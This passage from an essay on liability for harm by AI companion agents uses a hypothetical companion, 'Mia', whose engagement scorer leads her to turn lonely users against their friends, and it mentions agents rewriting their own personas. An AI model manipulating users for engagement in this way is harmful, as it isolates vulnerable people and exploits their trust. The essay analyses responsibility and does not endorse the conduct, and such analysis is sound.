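| Foreseeability | Both companies | Both companies | The developer in general terms, the hobbyist perhaps not |
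| Profit | Both companies | The company, and perhaps the developer indirectly | Probably nobody |
| Ability to prevent | The company easily, the developer partly | The company easily, the developer only before release | The hobbyist, if he understands the risk |

It makes more sense to judge each party by what it would have learned with reasonable effort than only by what it knew. Blaming people for what they didn't know seems unfair, but a test based only on knowledge gives them a reason to avoid finding out. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between providers so that none of them could see everything, while Google's research into the dangers of its models became evidence against it in Garcia's case. For Mia's maker, reasonable effort means checking what its scorer rewards. The hobbyist would have to read his sister's private conversations, which he has good reasons not to do.

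Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that it could not have known what the gunman planned. No developer could predict that this particular user would lose these friends, but any developer of a popular model can predict that people will build companions on it and optimise some of them for engagement. Being able to predict this obliges the developer to take some precautions, such as testing the model with a scorer, but does not make it responsible for everything that follows.

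Profit is a weak guide to blame, since the hobbyist earns nothing and his sister is just as ill. It is a better reason for making a company pay for harm when nobody was careless. If an app caused one €300,000 injury a year for every 100,000 subscribers, compensation would cost €3 per subscriber per year. A developer that sells access through an API also earns more when Mia keeps someone talking, because it charges by the amount of text.

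Mia's maker is responsible on all five grounds, whether it rents the model or downloads it. The developer's position depends much more on this choice, because once it has released the weights, it can't see what Mia writes or stop her, and it may earn nothing from her. It is still responsible for what it could foresee at release and for how it prepared the model, such as whether it trained the model to avoid turning people against their friends.

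The hobbyist's responsibility is the hardest to judge because he has nearly all the control but may have little idea of what a scorer does. If he were Mia's only user, he would arguably have accepted the risk himself. That argument would be weaker if the agent had rewritten its own persona overnight, as OpenClaw's agents can.

### Competing views of who should answer for it

A simple view is that responsibility should follow control. This view correctly holds Mia's maker responsible, because it chose the memory, the timer and the scorer. One objection is that a developer could then escape responsibility by publishing the weights, much as if a driver could avoid blame by letting go of the steering wheel. Defenders of the view can reply that the developer exercised control when it released the weights, so it should answer for that decision but not for each choice that deployers make later.

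Zhang proposes treating fine-tuning as reconfiguring a model's capability. If that is right, a deployer that fine-tunes a model does more than use what the developer made, and it should answer for the resulting abilities. It is debatable whether this also applies to memory, because memory doesn't alter the parameters and deleting the notes undoes its effect. But the effect can be very large, as Liang and colleagues found with notes from harmless chores. It seems reasonable to extend the idea to memory if it applies to the whole system instead of the model alone. Mia's maker would then be responsible because it chose what to save and when to use it, while a user who merely told Mia about a breakup would not be.

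This approach could also give developers an easy excuse, because nearly every deployer changes something, and the change may only have brought out an ability the model already had. A court or regulator could check by giving the original model the same task with and without the addition. If the model turned users against their friends just as readily without memory, adding memory wouldn't reduce the developer's share of the blame. The comparison might not favour developers, since memory had little effect on attachment in the trials that isolated it.

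Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care that would require both chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The article links some harms to memory and personification, and cites leaked documents in which Meta described training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Bhardwaj's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026) also argues that the makers should be accountable, and that US courts should enforce this.

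A duty of care works best when people agree on what counts as careful behaviour, and there is no accepted test for manipulation yet. The developer could say it was reasonable to leave memory testing to Mia's maker, while Mia's maker could say it was reasonable to trust the developer's results. If a court accepted both arguments, neither company would have breached its duty and the user would get nothing. The EU's liability without fault avoids this problem, although the user still has to establish a defect. The American proposal also protects only minors, although adults can become attached to a companion too.

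Many people want everyone involved to share responsibility. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses them. Sharing is fair when several parties contributed to the harm, but it can weaken each one's reason to prevent it. Suppose Mia's scorer causes €80,000 of harm a year and her deployer could fix it for €50,000. If the deployer and the developer each pay half the damages, the deployer saves only €40,000 by fixing the scorer, so it has no financial reason to do so. It would have one if it had to pay the full €80,000. A developer that provides its model through an API could solve this with a contract that makes the deployer pay all the damages its scorer causes, but a developer whose weights anyone can download usually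 has no such contract.

Shared responsibility can also leave nobody able to pay. Character Technologies entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the company sold for no more than that bid and had no other money, its creditors would recover at most 40% of what they are owed on average. Families whose lawsuits are still open could get less, because secured lenders are usually paid first. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the technology to remain in use under licence.

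If Mia's maker went bankrupt in the same way, the developer might avoid liability by proving that the app's design was to blame, or might be exempt because it gave the model away. The user would then have a valid claim against a company with no money. The directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. Companion apps could pay into one according to their number of users, or governments could require them to carry insurance. Neither would help the hobbyist's sister unless the scheme also covered harm from private agents.

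### When a deployer relies on a developer's inability claim

Suppose a developer publicly claims that its model can't manipulate people dangerously, so Mia's maker skips its own tests. The claim has then contributed to the harm. In many legal systems, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to people who reasonably rely on it, and the moral case is similar. On this view, publishing the claim should increase the developer's responsibility.

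But if publishing evidence could only increase a developer's responsibility, developers would test and publish less. A company that had never tested its model for manipulation would be in a better position than Google, which recruited hundreds of people to test its model and published the results. A developer that tests well also deserves some credit for taking care.

Each argument is right about a different kind of claim. A developer that describes exactly what it tested, and warns that the result doesn't cover memory, outreach or selected replies, gives Mia's maker enough information to see that its app needs further tests. If the maker relies on the result anyway, it deserves most of the blame for skipping those tests. A developer that simply announces that its model is safe invites people to rely on it for any product, and should bear more of the responsibility when they do. A developer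 that keeps quiet about a gap it knows of shouldn't be held less responsible than one that discloses it. Courts could prevent that by judging developers on what they could have found out with reasonable effort, whether or not they published anything.

A careful claim still wouldn't excuse a defective model, because under the EU directive a warning can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. Passing a test without memory would be weak proof of that, because researchers have already published experiments in which memory made models less safe.

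How much Mia's maker could reasonably rely on a developer's claim also depends on how easily the maker could spot its weakness. xAI's own document shows that its conclusion about Grok 4.20 rested on a codeword game against another model. A company building a companion for lonely people should notice that this is poor evidence, though a hobbyist might not. The person who receives Mia's messages has probably never read a model card, so the claim should affect only how the developer and the deployer split the compensation, not how much the injured person can recover.
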